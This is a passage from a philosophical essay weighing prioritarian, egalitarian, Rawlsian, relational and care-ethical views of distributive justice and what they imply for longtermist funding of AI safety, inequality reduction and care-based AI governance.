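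### Does longtermism survive priority to the worse off?

Strong longtermism is the view that what matters most about our present actions is how they affect the far future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) first argue for it on utilitarian assumptions and then check whether it holds without them. They argue that aversion to risk strengthens their case, because the work they favour reduces the risk of catastrophe. They then address priority to the worse off in one sentence, saying that much the same applies if one replaces utilitarianism with ex post prioritarianism.

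Both positions use a concave function, which gives the analogy some appeal, but they apply it to different things. A risk-averse utilitarian applies it to the total well-being in the world. Extinction leaves that total very low, so avoiding extinction gets extra weight. A prioritarian applies it to each person separately, and having few people in the world doesn't make those people badly off. The people whom extinction would prevent from existing would not have been poor or miserable. In the invented example they would have lived at level 64, which is why priority cut the value of X relative to Y.

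Even the first half of the analogy is open to dispute, because a surviving civilisation might go very badly. Mogensen discusses an argument that caution on behalf of future people therefore makes preventing extinction less desirable. He rejects its premise that respecting other people's attitudes to risk requires such caution when we choose for future generations. Still, the same effect appeared under the Cross-Cause Fund's worldview that mostly disregards the best outcomes, where the rating of AI safety went from very good to harmful.

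Greaves and MacAskill have a better argument in the size of their numbers. They estimate that $1 billion could cut existential risk by at least 0.001%. On their most restricted estimate of how many people the future will hold, every $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on bed nets saves about 0.025 lives. The ratio is 4,000 to 1, and on their main estimate of the future population it is 40 trillion to 1.

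Under total prioritarianism, no choice of g can close that gap. A child saved by a bed net who reaches level 16 gains at most g(16), while a future person at level 64 contributes g(64), which is larger for any increasing g. Concavity might make the two nearly equal, but it can never make the saved child count for more. Tarsney and Thomas (2022) argue more generally in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that views which add up a value for each individual, including prioritarianism, tend to put humanity's long-term survival ahead of the present generation's interests.

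The result is less secure with a critical level. With the same steep function −1/w and critical level of 25, saving a child from death at level 0.01 is worth about 4,100 future lives, just enough to exceed the restricted estimate. But if 64 units correspond to a good life of 80 years, level 0.01 is a baby less than a week old. For a child of about fifteen months, at level 1, the future is still worth about 100 times as much as saving the child. A critical level above 64 would turn the whole benefit of preventing extinction into a harm, however small the estimate.

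Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case from extinction alone may depend on controversial views about population. They respond by turning to risks from superintelligent AI that affect how well people live, in futures where a large population exists either way. Suppose 10 billion people would live at level 4 under a permanent tyranny and at level 64 otherwise. If the value of a life is the square root of its level, cutting the chance of tyranny by one in a million is worth 10,000 × (8 − 2) = 60,000. No critical level can change that figure, because the same number of people exist in both futures.

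This is a good reply to the worry about possible people, but giving priority to the worst off still doesn't favour the longtermist here. On the square-root scale, each unit the tyranny's victims would regain counts for 0.1 and each unit in Y counts for 0.2, because the people Y helps start out worse off. The analogy with risk aversion works properly only for futures worse than today's worst lives.

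So their conclusion is more defensible than the sentence they use to support it. If the future is very large, future lives add value, and the chance of influencing that future is anywhere near their estimate, priority to the worse off makes little difference. Someone who doubts any of these assumptions has a reason to resist the conclusion, but that reason is not priority to the worse off.

### Who are the worst off?

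Prioritarians look at absolute levels of wellbeing, so when someone lives doesn't matter in itself. If economic growth continues, most future people will be far richer than a subsistence farmer today, and small improvements to their lives will count for less. If priority is modelled with the square root, one more unit for someone at level 64 counts for only about 15% as much as one more unit for someone at level 1. This differs from discounting the future, which Greaves and MacAskill reject and which would defeat their argument. A prioritarian would give a destitute person in 2500 the same priority as a destitute person now.

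One might object that the worst off of all are those who never get to live. The total version in effect treats them as people at level zero, so giving more priority to the worse off can favour X, even though one might expect it to favour Y more strongly. If we replace the square root with the tenth root, which bends much more sharply, X wins again, by about 15,200 to 12,800. This happens because nearly all the weight now falls on the first unit of well-being in each life, which Y's beneficiaries already have and the 10,000 expected future people don't. Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Anyone who thinks it can't will see this result as an artefact of how the total version counts people, and will want a critical level or a separate principle for creating people.

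The future may also contain people much worse off than anyone alive. The square root is undefined for negative levels, so lives not worth living need another function. One candidate is g(w) = 1 − 2^(−w/10), which is increasing, concave and zero at zero. It gives a life at level 30 a value of 0.875 and a life at level −30 a value of −7, so one very bad life cancels eight good ones. A future with only these two kinds of life would be worse than no future if more than one life in nine were bad, whereas for a total utilitarian the threshold would be one in two.

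Every concave g that is zero at zero has this feature to some degree, and some philosophers consider it an advantage. It reflects the common thought that preventing a miserable life is more important than creating a happy one. In a screen, an estimate of how many future lives will be terrible therefore matters much more to a prioritarian than to a utilitarian, and such an estimate is very hard to make.

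We must also decide who counts as worst off among people alive now. Parfit distinguishes those who are worse off over their whole lives, those who are worse off at the moment, and those with the most urgent needs. He asks whether to fund a treatment that brings little relief from a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich, or to give poor people sports grounds and seaside holidays, which would do more good. Someone who puts urgent needs first would fund the treatment, while someone who considers whole lives would fund the sports grounds and holidays. Similarly, an American office worker who has just lost her job to AI may be in worse distress today than a farmer in Malawi, yet have had a far better life. The standard formula uses lifetime well-being, so it would give the farmer priority.

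### Objections and replies

The formula needs numbers for well-being, and some philosophers doubt that we have the right kind. John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism. If we relabel the levels in the invented example, 1, 16 and 64, with their square roots, 1, 4 and 8, utilitarian addition gives 80,000 for X and 120,000 for Y, the same as the prioritarian result. The usual reply is that we must first settle how to measure well-being on independent grounds, and not adjust the scale to fit a moral conclusion.

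McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, thinks there is a more basic problem. One could measure well-being by judging which of two gains is bigger or by asking which gambles are better for a person, and the two methods may disagree. The same ranking of outcomes might then be utilitarian on one measure and prioritarian on the other. McCarthy doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about how to distribute units whose meaning is so unclear, and he concludes that the Priority View is false. The reply to Broome works in principle, but it doesn't supply the independent measure. A funder who includes a prioritarian worldview in a screen has to choose a measure, and in a close case like X and Y that choice may decide the result.

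Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that prioritarians misjudge cases involving only one person. In one such case, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and must choose a treatment before she knows which.

| | If severe | If slight | Expected well-being | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
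| Treatment for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

If we care only about Anandi, it seems we should maximise her expected well-being and choose the second treatment. Ex post prioritarianism with the square root picks the first, although nobody else's interests are at stake. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this view wrongly treats one person's two possible futures like two people with competing claims.

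The objection matters for AI because a whole population can be in Anandi's position. Suppose everyone is at level 36, and deploying a new system would take them all to 81 or all to 1 with equal probability. Each person's expected well-being would rise to 41, but the expected square root of their well-being would fall from 6 to 5. An ex post prioritarian would have to oppose the deployment even though it raises everyone's expected well-being.

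Some prioritarians reply that their view applies only when people's interests conflict. This answers the objection from Anandi's case, and presumably the one from the shared gamble too, but it weakens the case for using the formula whenever everyone faces the same risk. Others accept the result and argue that a benefit is more urgent in the possible future where the person is badly off. A third reply is that any view that favours transfers from the better off to the worse off must sometimes either reject a gamble that is better for everyone in expectation, or prefer one option to another that turns out better whatever happens. Only utilitarians avoid this, because they are indifferent to who gets the benefits. The third reply is correct as far as it goes, but a committed utilitarian will take it as an argument for utilitarianism.

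The total version also has trouble with large populations. Total utilitarianism already implies that a vast number of people with lives barely worth living could be better than 10 billion very happy people, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Prioritarianism makes this problem worse because the larger population can be better even with much less total well-being. If value is the square root of well-being, 10 billion people at level 64 have a value of 80 billion, and 100 billion people at level 1 have a value of 100 billion. The second world is better, with less than a sixth of the total well-being. A critical level above 1 blocks this result, and so does averaging, but every known way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has serious objections. The choice among them matters a great deal for work on extinction risk, as the change in the value of X from 80,000 to −10,000 showed.

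Larry Temkin attacks the altitude analogy. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose people would benefit. In one version these people are much better off than everyone else in the universe, and in the other they are much worse off, though their own level of well-being is the same in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more in the second version. Prioritarians have to say that the benefit matters equally in both, and that the only regret in the first is that the asteroid can't reach anyone worse off. They add that if other people's levels affected the value of a benefit, we might need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whom to help today. Egalitarians can accept some of that oddity, because they think how people fare compared with one another matters in itself.

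## Equality, fair shares and enough for everyone

Egalitarians about outcomes, unlike prioritarians, think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group more than any other arrangement would. Sufficientarians hold that everyone should have enough, and that differences above that level matter little or not at all.

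### Four ways to divide

Suppose a society of three equal-sized groups can choose among four arrangements. The numbers are invented levels of lifetime well-being, and a person needs 49 to have enough.

| | Worst off | Middle | Best off | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 25 | A strict egalitarian |
| B | 36 | 36 | 64 | A follower of the difference principle |
| C | 25 | 36 | 100 | A prioritarian using the square root |
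| D | 9 | 49 | 49 | A sufficientarian who counts how many people have enough |

Every group is better off in B than in A. A strict egalitarian who insists on A would make everyone worse off for the sake of equality, which Parfit called levelling down. Few egalitarians go that far, because few care only about equality. Arneson's *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable* describes a welfare egalitarian who cares as much about the fair distribution of well-being as about its total. If we subtract the gap between top and bottom from the total, B comes first with 108, ahead of C (86), A (75) and D (67). The gap is only one possible measure of inequality, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002), no measure has strong support from common sense. Anyone who adds equality to a screen therefore has to pick a measure and defend it.

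The difference principle selects B because no other arrangement gets the worst-off group above 25. A prioritarian who uses the square root prefers C, by 21 to 20. With the steeper function −1/w she would choose B, but she would switch back to C if it raised the best off to 1,000. A follower of the difference principle would still choose B, however much the best off gained under C.

The table simplifies Rawls's view. His principle applies to a society's basic institutions and covers what he called primary goods, such as income and wealth, rather than well-being. Equal basic liberties take priority over it, so Rawls would reject B if it required jailing dissidents. Fair equality of opportunity also takes priority over it, and requires that people with the same talent and ambition have the same prospects whatever their family background.

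In Arneson's account, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that if it doesn't matter in itself how one person's condition compares with another's, then equality doesn't matter in itself either, because it is one such comparison. For Frankfurt, the important thing is that people have enough. Arneson replies that an egalitarian can grant all this and still care about fair distribution, which puts his own version of egalitarianism close to prioritarianism. Sufficientarians also disagree among themselves. Those who count how many people have enough would choose D, which leaves one group at 9 to get the other two over the threshold of 49. A sufficientarian who adds up everyone's shortfall below that threshold would choose B instead.

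### Is an empty world equal?

Nobody in an empty world is worse off than anybody else, so extinction would permanently end inequality. That would remove something bad if inequality is a bad feature that some populations have, but if equality is a good relationship between people, an empty world lacks that good.

A pluralist egalitarian who counts the well-being of future people will usually want them to exist even if they would be unequal. On the measure above, a future like B is worth 108 and an empty world 0. But if she also holds a person-affecting view, happy lives that never begin are no loss, while inequality between people who do live still counts against the future. B then scores −28, and extinction looks like an improvement. She could avoid this by counting inequality only when it is bad for someone. A screen could still produce the result by accident if its designer took the population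 setting from one worldview and the inequality penalty from another.

Egalitarians separately object to extinction as an event because it would permanently leave some people with much shorter lives than others. If everyone died tomorrow, an infant would have had a few months of life and her great-grandmother ninety years.

Sufficientarians can aim for as few people as possible to fall short of enough, or for as many as possible to have enough. These aims are equivalent when the population is fixed, but they can conflict over extinction. If the future would hold nine billion people with enough and one billion without, someone with the first aim would prefer extinction, because no one would then fall short, while someone with the second would prefer survival, because nine billion people would have enough. "Everyone should have enough" fits both aims, so including sufficiency in a screen settles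 nothing about extinction until someone chooses between them.

The difference principle gives an equally grim answer if we use it to rank whole futures. Adding people who live better than today's worst off doesn't change the minimum, and adding anyone who lives worse lowers it, so further generations can lower a future's rank but never raise it. But Rawls didn't propose the principle for this purpose. In a 1974 letter to the economist Edmund Phelps, which Meijers quotes in *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers* (2017), Rawls doubted that his view could determine the best size of population. The economist John Roemer gives a reason for similar doubts, which is that any number of people can divide their resources justly. On this reasoning, if two worlds of different sizes have both done so, neither is more just than the other, and an empty world is neither just nor unjust.

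Roemer's point applies only to the absence of future people. A catastrophe that killed eight billion living people would wrong them on any of these theories, so the case against it does not depend on a view about population.

### Rawls's duty to future generations

Rawls thought that we owe something to the people who come after us, but he wanted to avoid what utilitarianism might demand of the living. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* explains that if a utilitarian gives future well-being the same weight as present well-being, the living may have to save most of what they produce, and at least two thirds in one model by Kenneth Arrow. Under Rawls's just savings principle, each generation saves enough to build just institutions and, once these are secure, only enough to preserve them.

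To justify his principles, Rawls asked what self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know their place in society. To decide how much each generation should save for later ones, he assumed that these people all belong to one generation but don't know which. He saw that they would save nothing, because earlier generations have either saved or they haven't, and no agreement now can change that. At first he solved this by assuming that they cared about their descendants, which critics thought was ad hoc. Later, following a suggestion by the philosopher Jane English, he asked which principle any generation would want all earlier ones to have followed.

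This test has a gap concerning extinction. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines that one option is to consume everything and leave no descendants. If that option is open, the people choosing can work out that they must be the first generation, and they will choose that option because it gives them the most.

Mogensen tries to close the gap with evidential decision theory, on which the best option is the one you would most like to learn you will choose. If the parties treat their choice as evidence about history rather than a cause of it, choosing a principle under which many generations live is evidence that they may belong to a later, richer one. They may well prefer this to learning that they belong to the only generation. Even if this works, the parties favour a long future because they might live in a comfortable part of it, not because anyone has a claim to be born. They also lose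 this reason if later generations would live no better than a first generation that consumed everything.

We can have duties of justice to people who don't exist yet. Whoever is alive in 2150 will have a claim to tolerable institutions, even though our choices affect who those people are. But such a duty is conditional on there being people then, just as a promise to feed any guests who come isn't broken if no one comes.

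Meijers draws a stronger claim from Rawls. Rawls describes political society as a scheme of cooperation meant to continue indefinitely, and he writes that families must raise citizens "in appropriate numbers to maintain an enduring society". Meijers infers that a change in population is unjust if it undermines just institutions or prevents people from building them. He tests the idea on a generation of 10 million who spend their inheritance on champagne and fireworks. They leave a country that can support only one million people, and have few enough children to match. Meijers objects to the speed of this decline rather than to the smaller population as such, because so rapid a fall could leave too few workers to look after the old and could bring institutions down. He thinks controlled depopulation may be permissible.

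Rawls's duty could therefore support survival without appealing to numbers, but how strongly it does so depends on how we read it. If the duty is to keep institutions just for whoever lives under them, a society that peacefully dwindled to nothing would violate it only if the last members went without care. Extinction would always violate a duty to keep a just society going, however many people the future would have held. The remark about an enduring society fits this second reading better, though Meijers's tolerance of depopulation makes it less certain.

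On both readings, a permanent dictatorship would also be a disaster, because it would destroy just institutions even if everyone survived. This kind of reason doesn't grow with the number of future people, so it will look tiny beside the utilitarian's reason in a screen that adds up expected well-being, although a Rawlsian regards it as a requirement.

### Does inequality make catastrophe more likely?

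Someone unconvinced by these arguments might still oppose inequality because of its effects. Schmidt and Juijn (2023), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, argue that it lowers well-being in the short, medium and very long term. They consider only after-tax income inequality within rich countries, and ask whether slightly less of it would be better, other things being equal. They don't discuss how to reduce it or whether doing so would help the future more than other efforts.

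The short-term step covers the next 50 years. Schmidt and Juijn cite research that links a doubling of household income to a rise of about 0.3 points in life satisfaction, which supports counting income in doublings, as the Cross-Cause Fund does. They also cite studies that link inequality to lower life satisfaction even after allowing for household income, perhaps because people feel the system is unfair. Researchers dispute how much inequality worsens health, trust and crime, but the argument from the diminishing value of money is strong without those effects.

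The next step extends the period to between 500 and 1,000 years, long enough for small differences in economic growth to compound into enormous ones. If equality slowed growth, it could do more harm than good. Schmidt and Juijn report that studies from 1994 to 2014 split about evenly on whether it does. The study they trust most, by the economist Federico Cingano, covers rich countries and associates a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, with roughly 0.15% more growth a year. They conclude only that inequality is more likely to slow growth in these countries than to speed it up, which is about as much as the evidence supports. Cingano's effect came from the gap between the bottom 40% of households and everyone else. He found no harm to growth from the very rich getting richer, so his result gives little reason to think that AI fortunes in particular would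 slow growth.

The long-term step is the speculative one, as Schmidt and Juijn say themselves. They propose several routes from inequality to existential risk:

- **Climate.** In recent decades, more unequal rich countries have tended to emit more carbon. The association is fairly recent and runs the other way in poor countries. Even if it is causal, it has almost no bearing on AI.
- **Weaker institutions.** Wealthy groups capture governments, trust falls, and the state gets worse at providing public goods such as disaster planning. Schmidt and Juijn cite a sizeable literature on elite capture, and one study in which more equal countries had fewer deaths in natural disasters after allowing for income.
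- **Conflict.** Inequality may polarise politics, and polarisation raises the risk of war and arms races. In some periods, the correlation between income inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives reaches 0.95. Two things that both rise for decades will correlate closely whatever the cause, and Schmidt and Juijn accept that reverse causation or a third factor probably explains some of it.
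- **Less wisdom about technology.** Egalitarian countries may foster cooperative norms, which would help them manage dangerous inventions, including AI that improves itself. The evidence is that more equal societies give more aid and score better on a peace index. This is the weakest of the four.

They also consider the opposite possibility, that equality could add to the risk by speeding up growth and so bringing dangerous technology sooner. They leave the question open, and point out that an arms race between the United States and China could slow growth while speeding up destructive technology.

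The institutional route applies best to AI. Governments will have to regulate a small number of very rich companies, and Schmidt and Juijn's worry about concentrated industries with short-term interests applies to AI companies at least as well as to their examples of oil, gas and weapons. But a lower Gini coefficient wouldn't necessarily reduce these companies' influence, because a government could lower it by raising the incomes of the bottom 40% while leaving every large fortune intact. Robeyns (2025), in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future*, argues that policy has to address extreme wealth as well as poverty, and extreme wealth seems more relevant to AI.

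Schmidt and Juijn anticipate the objection that rich donors pay for much of the work on existential risk. They reasonably answer that modest reductions in income inequality would leave enough big donors, and that an investor who waits patiently for returns doesn't necessarily care about people in the far future.

When applied to AI, the argument has two problems more serious than this objection. First, only a few countries build the most capable systems, so greater equality in Denmark, for example, would do little to reduce the danger. Second, trust and social norms change slowly. If the most dangerous period for AI comes within a decade or so, a tax reform passed today may not affect them in time.

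### The claim to hold on most moral views

Schmidt and Juijn then test whether their conclusion holds across different moral views, a robustness screen they call a moral sensitivity analysis. Utilitarians should accept the conclusion at once. Egalitarians who object to inequality within countries have a further reason to accept it. Those who object equally to global inequality will find it harder to accept, because some policies, such as admitting more low-skilled migrants, can make the world more equal but the receiving country less equal. People who value health, knowledge or freedom for their own sake will mostly agree, since these tend to go with equality and extinction would end them all.

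Views on population create more difficulty. Schmidt and Juijn give people with average or person-affecting views the same reply as Greaves and MacAskill do, that some long-term work improves the lives of people who will exist anyway. They add that even a small credence in the total view will dominate an expected-value calculation because the future is so large. This second reply lets the total view outweigh the others without showing that they support long-term work, just as 6% credence in total utilitarianism outweighed the person-affecting view in the invented case of research against sharing.

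Schmidt and Juijn expect most non-consequentialists, who don't judge acts only by their results, to accept some duty to promote the good, which grows weighty when the stakes are this high. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) similarly argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the case for attending to the far future may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Many non-consequentialists already oppose large inequalities because they threaten fair opportunity or let some people dominate others. Libertarians are the obvious exception, since they may regard redistribution as a violation of property rights, although Robert Nozick left open whether such rights could give way to prevent a catastrophe.

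It is plausible that most moral views favour reducing inequality. But Schmidt and Juijn never estimate how much risk a given fall in inequality would remove, so their argument doesn't show how reducing inequality ranks against other priorities. The long-term part of the argument also rests on the same few mechanisms whichever moral view one holds, so if those mechanisms are weak, it fails on every view.

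The argument also doesn't transfer directly to sharing AI's gains with the world's poorest. Schmidt and Juijn leave global inequality mostly to future research, though they suggest that large gaps between countries might make poorer ones less willing to cooperate on shared dangers. This is a conjecture, but it could matter for an agreement on AI.

### Shares of the benefits and shares of the risks

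Distributive justice raises two separate issues about AI: who receives the income, treatments and tools it produces, and who bears the risk of being harmed by it. A cash dividend for a farmer in Malawi would increase her share of the benefits without changing her risk. Research that halved everyone's risk from loss of control would make her safer but give her no larger share of the benefits.

The existing distribution of income gives little reason to expect AI's benefits to spread by themselves. *Global Income Inequality by 2050* (2025), from the World Inequality Lab, projects that growth in developing countries will modestly raise the average income of the poorer half of humanity, while the top 1% continues to gain disproportionately. Taxes and transfers within countries appear insufficient on their own to substantially change this pattern. The projection suggests that how wages and profits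 are divided before tax matters more, and if AI's profits follow the same pattern, it will matter who owns the systems.

The risk of extinction can be unfair even if everyone faces the same chance of death. An AI company's shareholder and the Malawian farmer would both die, but only the shareholder stands to become rich if things go well, and the farmer had no say in whether to take the risk. A Rawlsian could object to that even if the expected benefits to the world exceeded the expected harm.

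Slowing development also shifts burdens from some people to others. It would lower the risk for both of them, but someone with a disease that AI might soon have cured could die waiting. Arneson observes that when we lighten the moral demands on one person, we increase them on whoever would have benefited. Here, some people will bear burdens whether developers proceed or are stopped, and fairness depends on who those people are.

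A screen that counts only total harm averted leaves out the benefits altogether. A transfer of AI profits scores only insofar as it prevents some harm, such as a death from malaria, and it scores nothing for correcting an unfair share. The risks do enter the calculation, but addition removes the information about who bears them. If pᵢ is the chance that person *i* suffers a harm of size *h*, the total expected harm is

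h × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

and swapping any two people's chances leaves the total unchanged.

Suppose a company could release a risky system in one of two ways. The first exposes each of the 100 million customers who use it to a one-in-a-million chance of death. The second exposes each of a million people in a country where the company sells nothing to a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Expected deaths are 100 either way, so the screen gives a project that prevents the first release the same score as one that prevents the second.

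## Care and equal standing

The million people the second release would endanger could object both to the risk and to how it was imposed on them. A company they have no dealings with decided that they would bear it, and they had no way to refuse. Halving the risk would make them safer, but the company would still be deciding for them. Relational egalitarians, who think equality consists in people standing as equals, without domination or inferior status, consider this wrong in itself. A care ethicist would ask who these people are, who depends on them and what they say they need. Neither view starts from an amount of well-being to increase or distribute.

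### Equality as a relationship

In *What is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) mainly criticises luck egalitarianism. As Arneson (1999) summarises it, luck egalitarians want to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people neither chose nor brought on themselves. Anderson opens by asking whether recent academic defences of equality could be more embarrassing if conservatives had secretly written them. One of her examples is Philippe Van Parijs's argument that the state must support able-bodied surfers who don't want to work.

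Anderson thinks the point of equality is to end oppression and build communities whose members relate to one another as equals. Suppose two cleaners earn the same wage, but one can appeal against dismissal and the other keeps her job only while her employer likes her. They have unequal standing despite their equal pay. It may be fine for a surgeon to earn three times what a teacher earns, if neither has to defer to the other. What people own still matters, because someone can be too poor or too ill to take part in public life as an equal. Her view resembles sufficiency, except that the threshold is whatever a person needs to have equal standing.

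If a small group gained permanent control of the most capable AI systems, tripled everyone's income and governed kindly, a utilitarian who objected would have to predict that the group would stop governing kindly, or that people would do even better without it. A relational egalitarian would object even if neither prediction held, because nobody could remove the group or make it answer for what it does.

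The view also affects how to share AI's gains. If a company sends money to poor households but can stop whenever it likes, they are richer but still at its mercy, which they would not be if they could claim the payment in court. Technical work against loss of control is harder to judge by this view. A system that reliably does what its operator wants protects everyone from that danger but also makes the operator more powerful, so it matters who the operator is.

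If society owes people health care because they need it to live as equals, it is unclear what it owes to someone with a terminal illness, or to someone whose mental disability would prevent her from living as a social equal even with treatment. Teaching notes on Anderson from Pomona College raise this problem and concede that equality isn't everything and that we also have humanitarian reasons to look after people. Care ethicists begin with people in these situations.

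### Dependence and particular needs

In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan compares how two eleven-year-olds answer a dilemma about a man who can't afford the drug his wife needs to survive. Jake says he should steal it, because a life is worth more than money. Amy wonders whether he could borrow the money, and what would happen to his wife if he went to prison. Jake scored higher on the usual scale of moral development. Gilligan thought Amy was working on a different problem, which was how to meet the wife's need without breaking the relationships everyone involved relied on.

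Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, builds an ethics out of such thinking. When her baby cries at night, she feels she must do something, and she also wants to. With a person she doesn't much like, the feeling may be faint or absent, and she has to summon it because she values being someone who cares. She rejects the common requirement that if one person ought to do something, anyone in sufficiently similar circumstances ought to do it too, because she thinks circumstances are rarely similar enough. Faced with a hypothetical dilemma, she would ask for more information and, ideally, talk to the people involved and see their faces.

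Virginia Held, another philosopher of care, stresses that dependence is ordinary. Every adult was once a child whom somebody kept alive, and most will need looking after again. A theory that starts with independent adults making agreements therefore leaves out the work of raising them.

This way of thinking makes care ethicists suspicious of rules that rank strangers by how much good a dollar would do them. The utilitarian Peter Singer argues that people in rich societies do something seriously wrong if they give less than 1% of their income to relieve the worst poverty. Noddings, in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, refuses to condemn people who give less, because a family may face a college bill, house repairs or a parent who needs to move into assisted living. In an example that many readers will think supports Singer, she even defends spending hundreds of dollars that might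 have saved a child in Africa on an operation for the family dog, because the owner took personal responsibility for the dog.

### How far care reaches

In 1984 Noddings wrote that she was "not obliged to care for starving children in Africa". She argued that caring has to be completed by the other person's response, and that she could not make this possible without abandoning people she was already bound to look after. Her obligations depend on whether a relationship exists or could exist now, and on how far the other person's responses could develop. A stranger at the door can therefore have a claim on her that a needier stranger abroad lacks. She admits that people reasonably dread the stranger nearby who may ask for more than they can give. She allows that she may choose to help the distant children, but calls universal love an illusion.

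In her later essay, Noddings distinguishes caring-for, which happens face to face, from caring-about, concern for people one will never meet. Someone who cares about distant people has to trust an organisation to help them, but bandits may steal the food, or the people may have needed something else more. She would make large-scale relief a task for nations, since governments don't face the sudden emergencies that families do. Nations could also help to set up circles of care where people need help, so that outsiders don't arrive with their own assumptions about what people lack.

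The change matters for anyone who funds AI work on a large scale. Her original limit protects a person whose time and energy would run out. Ministries and foundations have no family to care for, so her reasons for excusing individuals from attending to people far away don't apply to them.

Joan Tronto, a political scientist, takes this political route more fully. She and Berenice Fisher define care broadly, as whatever people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it well. That covers sewage works and safety inspections as well as bedtime. Tronto divides care into five phases:

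- caring about, which means noticing a need;
- caring for, which means taking responsibility for it;
- care giving, which is the actual work;
- care receiving, when the carer finds out from the recipient whether the work helped;
- caring with, when citizens share these tasks on terms of trust and equality.

In her view, a democracy has to decide who does this work and who can pass it on to others. A company that releases a voice-cloning tool and leaves banks and grandchildren to deal with the fraud has passed the work on to them. People can see that the company owes the victims something without loving or even meeting them.

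Tronto also warns that colonial rulers have used the language of care to justify their rule. A carer who decides alone what other people need can end up dominating them, which is a good reason to combine care with equal standing.

### Care for people who don't exist yet

Noddings comes closest to discussing possible people when she writes about abortion. She calls an early embryo an "information speck" with no sanctity of its own. If its mother already loves it as the child she and a man she loves will have, it belongs to the family through what Noddings calls formal chains of relation, and the mother may find that she cannot destroy it. Obligation depends on when a relationship begins rather than when life begins, and it grows as the fetus becomes more able to respond. On this account, a hoped-for grandchild might have some faint claim on us, but someone who could live in the year 3000 has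 none, because they cannot respond to us as a starving child abroad could if we went there.

Thomas Randall, in *Frontiers of Care*, tries to extend care ethics to future generations by abstracting the values of good care from the personal relationships in which we find them. Future generations depend completely on what people do now, and care ethicists study this kind of one-sided dependence. He argues that people now should secure the conditions for good caring relations to flourish later. This is a duty to provide enough, so it doesn't ask us to create as many happy people as possible. Someone who follows Noddings may doubt that this is still care, because people born in 2300 can't respond to us the way a baby smiles back at whoever feeds her.

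Janna Thompson's *The ethics of intergenerational relationships* (2020) defends another relational account, on which we have obligations to future people only because they are our descendants or successors. A total utilitarian might accept a future in which happy machines replaced humanity. On Thompson's account, we have no reason to bring that future about unless the machines would count as our successors, which is at least debatable.

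Neither account clearly requires that future people exist. Randall's duty is ambiguous in the same way as Rawls's duty to preserve just institutions. It may apply only if people are born later, or it may require that caring relationships continue.

### What extinction would destroy

Care ethicists don't need to resolve that ambiguity to oppose extinction. Extinction would kill everyone who now gives or receives care. It would also end relationships that people expected to continue, such as a parent's with a young child. These losses are enormous even if possible people have no claim to be born.

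Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. A total utilitarian may think that killing the last 1% makes a far greater difference than killing the first 99%, because it ends the future. For a care ethicist, the war with survivors already does most of the damage, because it destroys most relationships. If the survivors were a random 1% of the population, both people would survive in only one relationship in 10,000. Families would tend to live or die together, so the real number would be higher, but still very small. On this view, killing the remaining 80 million or so people would be another terrible loss and would end any chance of rebuilding, but it wouldn't be far worse than the deaths of the first 99%.

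A funder who cares mainly about possible future people has a strong reason to put a small risk of extinction from AI ahead of a larger risk of an AI catastrophe from which humanity would recover. Care gives a weaker reason for that ranking and may well reverse it.

A peaceful extinction, in which people stopped having children, would wrong fewer people, but the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. Machines might do some of that work, but in Malmö University's interview *Tronto* (2024), Tronto denies that AI solutions can substitute for care.

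### Birhane and Tang on AI

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane applies relational ethics to software that sorts people and predicts their behaviour. In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), she argues that such systems disproportionately harm the most vulnerable people, and that the usual technical fixes don't put those people at the centre. She wants ethics to be a habit among people who work with data, not merely a method they apply. Her argument is about how to build and judge systems already in use. Concluding that this work should come before preventing loss of control would require further premises about how likely and how bad each harm is.

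Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, has worked with Caroline Green at Oxford to turn Tronto's ethics into six design principles for AI: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. An AI system should notice people institutions overlook, and someone should be accountable for its failures. People it harms should be able to contest its actions and force a repair. Users should be free to leave, and every system should be able to hand over its work or shut down. Tang's model is the *kami*, a spirit in Japanese tradition that belongs to one place. A school and a clinic would each have their own civic assistant, open to inspection and replacement.

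The slides *⿻ Plurality* explain why Tang chose care ethics. Rules of mutual obligation assume that the parties are roughly equal, which people and a much faster AI system may not be. Care ethics assumes inequality from the start. But the theory was about human carers, and Noddings insists that someone can do caregiving work without caring at all. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference* reports that the philosopher Anya Daly similarly warned of "care washing", where a system appears caring without any such motive. Tang's principles mostly avoid this problem by asking for accountability and repair, which don't depend on what a machine feels.

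Tang offers Taiwan's response to fraudulent advertisements as an example of the approach. In 2024, deepfakes of trusted public figures were promoting false investments and cures. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected people and chose 447 by lottery to mirror the population. The participants deliberated online in 44 rooms while AI transcribed and summarised the discussions. Their main package of recommendations won 85% support, and advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year. Tang credits the fall to giving people a voice. But the citizens had recommended measures concrete enough to enforce, and enforcing them might have worked just as well if officials had written them. The case is better evidence that ordinary people can agree on rules for AI than that deliberation itself reduced the fraud.

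All of this is about how AI systems should behave and who should govern them. A funder also needs to know which work to pay for, and a few of Tang's claims are relevant to that.

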